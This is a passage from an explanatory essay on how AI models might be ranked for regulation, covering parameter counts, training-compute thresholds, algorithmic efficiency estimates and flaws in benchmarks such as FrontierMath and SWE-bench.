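Shared mistakes provide some indirect evidence of distillation. Li took obscure factual questions that two models both answered wrongly and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies almost never did, and the median rate was zero. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max between 36% and 50% of the time. Li attributes this to Baidu training ERNIE heavily on a mixture of other models' outputs. The overlap doesn't show how much that training improved ERNIE.

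Parameter count also no longer determines the hardware a model needs, because each parameter can be stored at lower precision. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits, it takes up 35, so 140 gigabytes could hold a 280-billion-parameter model. The rounding can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't change the parameter count.

Users may not be able to tell when a company runs a model at low precision. Li cites research in which statistical tests on a model's text often failed to detect it. In another study he cites, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models produced outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. Models with the same name and parameter count can therefore behave differently, and low precision is one possible cause.

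### Reasoning at inference

Written-out reasoning can improve a model's answers without changing its parameters, even in factual recall, where one might expect it to help least. Li found that on a set of very obscure questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% correctly without reasoning and 46.4% with it. This gain was unusually large. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, accuracy on all of Li's questions rose by only 2.3 percentage points on average, and in 12 pairs it did not rise at all.

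Reasoning gives developers another incentive to keep models small. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, speed and cost per token matter much more. A small model can also make several attempts at a problem for the price of one attempt by a large model.

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model solves a certain problem half the time. For the same compute, a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

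1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The small model does better as long as there is a way to identify the right answer among the ten. A program can do this by checking proofs or running tests on code, but many other tasks have no comparable check.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) built this trade-off into the Chinchilla formula. They fitted it to 106 models on eight tasks and found that developers who plan for repeated attempts should make models much smaller and train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Models they trained this way did better than Chinchilla-style ones for the same inference compute. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the result to frontier models is a large extrapolation.

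Erdil doubts that this favours small models indefinitely, because a small model may lose track of long reasoning or miss patterns needed to solve a harder problem. He expects small models to do better when the inference budget is tight and larger ones to overtake them as it grows.

### The shrinking of frontier models, and the secrecy around it

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 but not GPT-4, and its main competitors have been similarly secretive about their leading models. This alone would make parameter count hard to use in a rule unless the rule also required companies to disclose it.

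Without official figures, Erdil estimated model sizes in December 2024 from prices and speeds. A smaller model costs less to run and can produce tokens faster. OpenAI was charging $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. It served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, against at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version. Using a model of running costs on Nvidia's H200 chips, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, but said this could easily be off by a factor of two. He guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive.

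On these figures, GPT-4o had a ninth as many parameters as GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had between a quarter and a fifth as many. Erdil concluded that frontier models had become nearly ten times smaller than GPT-4, which was about ten times the size of GPT-3. He attributed the reversal to Chinchilla, the cost of serving many more users, distillation and reasoning at inference. Another cause was synthetic data, which lets developers use compute to produce better training text instead of training a larger model.

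That estimate is now dated. Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the move to Chinchilla's ratio could happen only once and better chips make larger models affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Among models with published sizes, DeepSeek V4 Pro has come close to his figure for GPT-4.

### How many parameters a fixed score requires

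Another way to measure the change is to find the smallest model that reaches a given test score. Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2025 did this for a score of 60% on MMLU. Its example for 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and its example for 2024 was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

Starting from PaLM exaggerates the fall in the number of parameters needed, because Chinchilla had already scored 67.6% with 70 billion parameters shortly before Google announced PaLM. Measured from Chinchilla, the number fell about 18-fold, halving about every six months instead of every three and a half.

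The proposed "densing law" generalizes this kind of progress. As Li describes it, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, so the number of parameters needed to get a given score would fall by a factor of about eleven in a year. But Li's example is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. That is a tenfold reduction in about three years, which means a doubling time of around eleven months. The trend is clear enough, but its rate depends heavily on which models and tests one compares.

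Li collected the scores that companies had published for their open-weight models and estimated how fast scores had risen for models of a given size. The rate varied greatly by test. Scores rose by about 2 percentage points per month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by about 0.6 points per month on MMLU. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, they rose by only 0.03 points per month, though Li had SimpleQA scores for just ten models.

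### What parameter count still predicts

Parameter count is still a useful guide to how much memory a model needs and how much compute it uses to produce each token. It is also a fairly good guide to how many facts the model can recall.

Li explains the difference between facts and skills by how well they compress. A better training method can pack the same skill at arithmetic or reasoning into fewer parameters. But a model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to use some of its space to store it. Earlier research that Li cites found that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

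To measure this, Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, 200 per level. A language model wrote most of the easy ones. Most of the harder ones came from databases and asked for facts such as the year an institution was founded or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. He removed questions that a model could answer by reasoning, checked for ambiguous names, and scored models on the remaining 1,311.

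Li assigned most questions to levels by testing them on six models of increasing strength. A question belonged to the fourth level, for example, if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. A model's overall accuracy is its average score across the seven levels, with no penalty for wrong answers.

Li then plotted accuracy against the logarithm of parameter count for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A straight line explained 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

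Li found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy across the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the sample, while active parameters accounted for only 41%. This would be expected if facts are spread across all the experts, including those that are idle for any given token. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it means that total parameters predict a model's knowledge better than active parameters do, even though active parameters determine its training compute.

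Li also tested whether the densing law applies to facts. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points per month, which he could not distinguish from zero. The law's doubling every 3.5 months would have produced a rise of 1.29 points per month. Li calls this a falsification of the densing law, which is too strong, since he accepts that the law holds for reasoning. The result suggests that a small new model may reason as well as a large old one and still recall far fewer facts.

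### Estimating the size of closed models

Li's line can also be used in reverse, to estimate from a closed model's accuracy the size of an open-weight model expected to score the same. To test the method, he left out each of the 93 open-weight models in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%.

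Li's 90% interval for a single model extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction, even though the R² is 0.91. The largest model in the sample is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest, so a line can fit the whole range well and still miss individual models by a wide margin.

| Model | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
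| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

If these estimates are roughly right, the largest closed models of 2026 have more parameters than Erdil estimated for GPT-4, and his forecast of renewed growth was correct. But the estimates at the top of the table are less certain than their intervals imply, because hardly any of the open-weight models Li used to fit the line are that large.

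The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is almost certainly too low. When the models answer without reasoning, Li's estimates for the Opus series go from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and then 236 billion for version 4.8. The later models decline to answer much more often when they are unsure, and a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer, so Li doesn't think the models shrank. This effect can be large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, but on one of the harder levels Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet only 15%. Based on the scores alone, 3.7 Sonnet would appear to be more than 20 times as large as Sonnet 4.

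The estimates also depend on the scoring rule. An earlier version of Li's study subtracted points for wrong answers. Two outside readers found that his scoring didn't match his description and that the estimates for frontier models depended heavily on the size of the penalty. Li dropped the penalty and began reporting intervals. He says changing the penalty can still move estimates by a factor of two or three, depending on the company.

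Li's results also raise doubt about how much frontier models shrank after GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on his questions and GPT-4o scored 65.4%. If GPT-4o had a ninth as many parameters, as Erdil estimated, Li's line predicts a gap of about 15 points. The actual gap was 3.2 points, which would correspond to GPT-4 having only 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count. GPT-4o may have been larger than Erdil estimated, GPT-4 may have been smaller, or GPT-4 may have stored fewer facts per parameter than the later models Li used to fit the line.

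## Why does training compute not settle the matter?

Ranking models by training compute avoids the worst errors of ranking them by parameter count. For instance, it distinguishes the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which a rule based on size would treat as equal. The United States and the European Union both chose compute when they first tried to identify the most powerful models.

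### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. More compute lowers a model's loss, and models with lower loss usually perform better on tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, or if it fails while many people rely on it. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose, and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

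Much of the case for using training compute is practical. A developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and amount of data, and has good reason to, since a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. Compute can also be estimated from the number of chips and how long they ran, which a cloud company can see without seeing the model's design or training data. An Nvidia A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations per second, so 20,000 of them would need about six months at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

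Compute is also harder to manipulate than test scores. A company can deliberately make its model do badly on a test, but with a given method it can't use much less compute without getting a worse model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold leaves out small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that training costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, assuming cheap chip rental and counting only the final run.

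Checking compute from outside may be harder than this suggests. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that a developer could split a run among several data centres and keep each part below the level at which the operator has to identify its customer. Transformer's opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to risk getting caught lying to a government about it. That is plausible for well-known companies, but it covers only what a government could find out. The public has to rely on rough estimates for many leading models.

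Even so, of the four tests for a definition, compute does badly only at tracking what people care about.

### How much less compute the same ability needs each year

Heim and Koessler's argument about evasion assumes a fixed training method, but methods keep improving. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Published estimates for language models are all faster, with the compute needed falling by a factor of anywhere from about 3 to about 60 a year.

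The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla loss formula in which each parameter and training token counts for more in later years, at a constant rate of growth. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of about 2.7 per year. This estimate covers only pretraining and can't separate better algorithms from better data. Extended over 2014 to 2023, it implies a gain of about 22,000 times, but they didn't observe a gain as large as 10,000 times anywhere in their data.

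Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a scale of capability built from 38 benchmarks instead of loss. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they needed to know how much capability compute buys when the recipe stays the same. They had enough data for only three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points whenever compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among frontier models, capability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly saving is therefore

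e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends largely on the slope, which comes from the twelve Llama models. Using only Llama 2 gives about 4 times a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The researchers could not explain the difference. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. The researchers left out distilled models because the count would not include the compute used to train the teacher model.

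The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the least compute needed to reach a given score falls once some model has reached it. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by score on the Artificial Analysis index and, for each score level, fits a line through the models that set successive records for least compute. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 per year on the median line and by 57 on a weighted average, which the title rounds to 60. But each line has only a handful of models on it, and the individual rates range from 2 to nearly 30,000. The writer forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

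Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the benchmark scale, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* that the result depended on a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. When the writer removed them, the estimates changed from 16 and 57 to 16 and 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and because reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. But he agreed that 3 was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

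| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Measure of ability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3 times | Loss | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6 times (1 to 50) | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | Frontier models, without distilled ones |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Artificial Analysis index | Cheapest model to reach a score, 2023–2025, with post-training |

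The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A developer who is catching up can train on the leader's outputs and already knows the target can be reached, so catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier. The MIRI estimate also includes gains from post-training, which the estimate of 3 leaves out.

How fast the required compute falls greatly affects a rule based on a compute threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly what some dangerous ability takes to reach today. Two years later, a developer could reach the same ability with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ if it falls by a factor of 6, and 2.8 × 10²² if it falls by a factor of 60. Lowering the threshold to keep up would apply the rule to more and more small companies and university groups. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and leave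 regulators to weigh it.

Anson Ho, first author on both academic estimates, now has a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he admits that one of his own papers assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic, has argued that dropping this assumption could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

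There may be no fixed rate for converting one year's FLOP into another's, because the compute saved by a better design can depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. As Ho relates, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³, the factor would exceed 20,000. That is a very long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. But if it is even roughly right, some of the measured progress came from larger runs, in which a few old ideas saved more compute.

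### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain.

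GPT-5 was still clearly better. It scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year of normal progress at the frontier. Going by the slopes of the three Llama families, a developer who increased only compute would have needed 16 to 106 times as much for the same gain.

Reinforcement learning let developers improve models with little additional training compute. They used it to train the reasoning models that appeared from September 2024 on problems whose answers software can check, usually having the model write out a long chain of working first. Until then, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so tripling post-training compute added only about 2% to the total. With the new methods, tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute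 did.

Epoch AI estimates that this let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. The estimate is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

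OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning takes many good problems and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive to run on a larger model. OpenAI was also short of time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that it saw this as a disaster.

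More compute still improved models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain over GPT-4 from roughly ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or better. This relationship between compute and capability held for a fixed training recipe, which OpenAI later changed.

Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it would then take a lot of compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

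GPT-5 was an extreme case of a general pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold per year, yet most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much as GPT-4 had. Models improved rapidly over this period, but training compute hardly distinguished the leading ones from earlier ones.

### Compute spent after training

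Reinforcement learning teaches a model, among other things, to make good use of more inference compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about forty times as much, although the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

Reasoning can raise a model's score substantially. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index without reasoning and 50 with it, according to the discussion of MIRI's estimate. A ranking by training compute would place both versions equally.

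In 2024, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, Hyperdimensional judged that neither would have counted as a covered model under SB 1047. California's governor had just vetoed the bill, which was meant for the next generation of frontier models.

Transformer suggests counting inference compute as well, but it isn't obvious which amount to count. The total across all users depends largely on how popular a model is. The amount per answer depends on a setting that the customer may control, so the same model could move above or below a threshold from one request to the next. A rule could use the highest setting the developer offers, but customers can use more compute than that by running the model many times and keeping the best result.

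### What counts as training?

Even the total for training alone depends on which stages are counted. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They also argue that other companies fine-tune the same model so often that re-measuring each version would be impractical. A recital in the EU's AI Act instead counts the compute used for everything meant to enhance a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

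Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take another 2 × 10²⁵. A "teacher" model with a trillion active parameters generated 10 trillion of the 40 trillion tokens, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference. The developer had trained the teacher on 20 trillion tokens, and had abandoned a first attempt at the new model halfway through pretraining.

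| Item | Adds (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating the synthetic data | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.12 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.32 × 10²⁶ |
| The abandoned run | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.68 × 10²⁶ |

The model would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by Heim and Koessler's count and above it by the European one. The highest total is 3.7 times the lowest. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little as long as the compute of large runs grows about fourfold a year. They are right when the models being compared are a generation apart, but for a model near a threshold, the method determines whether the rule applies.

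If the teacher's training compute counts, any small model that learned from it has a total above 10²⁶, however weak it is. Leaving the teacher out omits much of the compute that produced a distilled model's ability. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

Failed runs raise a similar difficulty. Counting them makes a careless developer's model look more powerful than an identical one from a careful developer, but excluding them gives a company a reason to label part of its work as an experiment. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, which would reverse their ranking by compute.

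Developers can also merge two trained models, for instance by averaging their parameters, with hardly any further computation. A rule for counting training compute could assign the merged model the sum of the two models' totals, the larger total, or almost nothing. If both models were fine-tuned from the same base model, the sum would count that base model's pretraining twice.

### Effective compute

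Researchers have tried to repair the measure by adjusting it for better methods. Effective compute is the amount of compute that an older method would have needed to reach the same performance:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method matches an old one with a fifth of the compute, a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023 the physical compute used in the largest runs grew about a millionfold and algorithmic efficiency grew about 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

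An outsider can't observe this number because it compares a real model with a hypothetical one trained with the old method at a much larger scale. A developer can estimate it by training a series of small models with each method and extending the two curves, but that takes the developer's code, data and spare compute. An outsider has only the finished model's scores and perhaps an estimate of its training compute, and can't tell from these how much of a high score comes from a better method, how much from a teacher model and how much from practice on similar tests.

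One commenter in the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* compared GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, starting from an estimate that GPT-4.5 had used 100 to 200 times as much pretraining compute as either. After adjusting for the smaller models' sparser design and longer training, the commenter put the advantage at 70 to 140 times. The adjustments depend on a guess about GPT-4.5's design and leave out differences in data and post-training.

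The efficiency gain also depends on the measure of performance. A method may reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 4, but the compute needed to reach a given score on a coding test by a quite different factor. Heim and Koessler find effective compute promising and think companies can already use it internally, for example to decide when to run safety tests on a model in training. They advise regulators not to use it for now.

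### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the link between compute and risk is changing too fast for a fixed threshold to work, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that nobody had justified the figures of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. She also says the laws defined FLOP so loosely that companies could easily exploit the gaps.

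Examples of small models beating large ones can be weaker evidence against training compute as a measure than they seem, because they compare parameters rather than compute. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion, but BLOOM had trained on only 366 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model would use about as much compute as BLOOM if it trained on 8 trillion tokens, so two models this different in size could have used similar amounts of compute.

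Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. In their scheme, compute only determines which models a regulator examines, and tests of those models then determine what the developer has to do. They compare this with the EU's rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they pose. The number of users doesn't measure harm, but it helps identify which platforms to examine. *Transformer* adds that without some such filter, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests of dangerous abilities, which many start-ups could not afford.

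Hooker was right that the relationship was about to change. Heim and Koessler expected any shift to be gradual, yet less than a year passed between the first reasoning models and GPT-5. Their advice to ignore post-training compute because it is small is also out of date. They were more cautious about its effects, predicting only that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. That has been true so far. If a GPT generation means a hundredfold increase in training compute, a tenfold saving is half a generation on a logarithmic scale.

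The idea of using training compute as a first filter, to choose which models to test, has survived in part. But the filter can miss capable models, and the tests can't correct this because nobody runs them on models the filter didn't select. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds.

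Defenders can answer that a filter needs to catch a dangerous ability only when it first appears, and that DeepSeek was following more expensive models. Transformer limits its argument to first appearances too, but it also suggested putting the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people then expected for GPT-5. A threshold set a little below 10²⁷ would have missed GPT-5. A lower one, near GPT-4's own compute, is a safer way to catch new abilities, but it also covers many models that turn out to be harmless and does little about the cheaper copies that follow.

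Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain top percentage of the year's models, combined with an index of several performance measures. This would follow the frontier better than a fixed number of FLOP. But before training, a developer can't know what its rivals will release that year, and it can't measure performance until it has a model to test.

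## Why do benchmark scores not settle the matter?

A benchmark measures what a finished model can do, while parameter count and training compute measure what went into it. But a benchmark score also depends on the choice of problems, the software around the model, the budget and the marking, and evaluators can change any of these without changing the model. A model that solves 40 of 41 hard mathematics problems is therefore not necessarily more powerful, even at mathematics, than one that solves 36.

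### How a score is produced

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In the test that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes, the model gets a problem and written instructions. It can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, the software makes it submit an answer in its next message, and at 1,000,000 tokens the conversation ends. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing.

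Each of these choices affects the score. A higher token limit would help models that reason for a long time, and web search would help on problems that build on published results. Because there is no partial credit, a solution with an error only in its last line scores the same as one that is wrong from the start.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts this in an equation, which in simplified form is

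score = h(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + error

The function h depends on the benchmark and its version. The protocol includes the prompt and the tools, and the judge is whatever marks the answers. Two scores compare two models fairly only if everything except the models' ability is the same, and even then chance affects the scores. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems when evaluators used its web app and six when they used Epoch AI's own software. Across both runs, it solved eight different problems.

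### Saturated tests and tests that are too hard

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right.

The scores in between came from two versions of the test. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced a corrected problem set in June. Epoch AI had fixed 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original set. We can't tell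 how much of the rise from 38% to 88% came from better models rather than from the corrections.

A saturated test cannot rank the best models because a problem that all of them solve gives no information about which is better. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, so scores are based on the other 41, and Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40. A far more capable model could solve only one more, and a model about as good as Astra could do the same with a little luck. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, with older ones more likely to be.

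The usual remedy is a harder test, but weaker models then score close to zero. When Epoch AI ran five models on its unsolved Erdős problems, all except Astra scored 0%. The other four probably differ in mathematical ability, and a model from 2023 would presumably have scored 0% too. A test that separates the strongest models of one year may therefore be useless for comparing them with models from a few years earlier.

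Evaluators can try to link an old test to its replacement by running the same models on both. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.3 points on the new one. The relationship was roughly one to one when Costa converted the scores to log-odds, and nearly two to one with plain logarithms. How much progress the new scores represent therefore depends on the choice of scale. Six models are also too few to settle the relationship on any scale. Costa estimates that a sample of that size would reliably detect only departures from one to one of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 models.

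### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from an issue that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Its change must then pass all of a set of hidden tests, which check that it solves the problem and breaks nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

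Many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

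In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for something the description left out. For example, one description covered only one bug, while the tests covered three.

If a model could not legitimately solve any of the 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark may have been close to saturated even though its scores seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

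OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited this benchmark too, after frontier models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

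The flaws in SWE-bench Pro could raise scores as well as lower them. Some tests were incomplete enough to pass a partial fix, and the engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. This may help explain how a model scored 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure may be higher partly because it also includes tasks that were too easy to pass. OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, since it competes on these tests, but the tasks are public and anyone can check the flaws it describes.

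The FrontierMath problems had a similar share of errors, even though specialists wrote them from scratch. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. Such errors can mislead. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier case in which several models had correctly answered a public problem as it was worded, but the wording was wrong.

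Epoch AI reports that after the correction, all the models scored higher but ranked in much the same order. Faulty tasks may therefore have little effect on a ranking, as long as they lower all models' scores about equally and the scores are not too close. They are a bigger problem for a rule with a fixed cutoff. If a law had applied to any model scoring above 50% on FrontierMath, the correction alone could have made a model subject to that law.

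### One model, two harnesses

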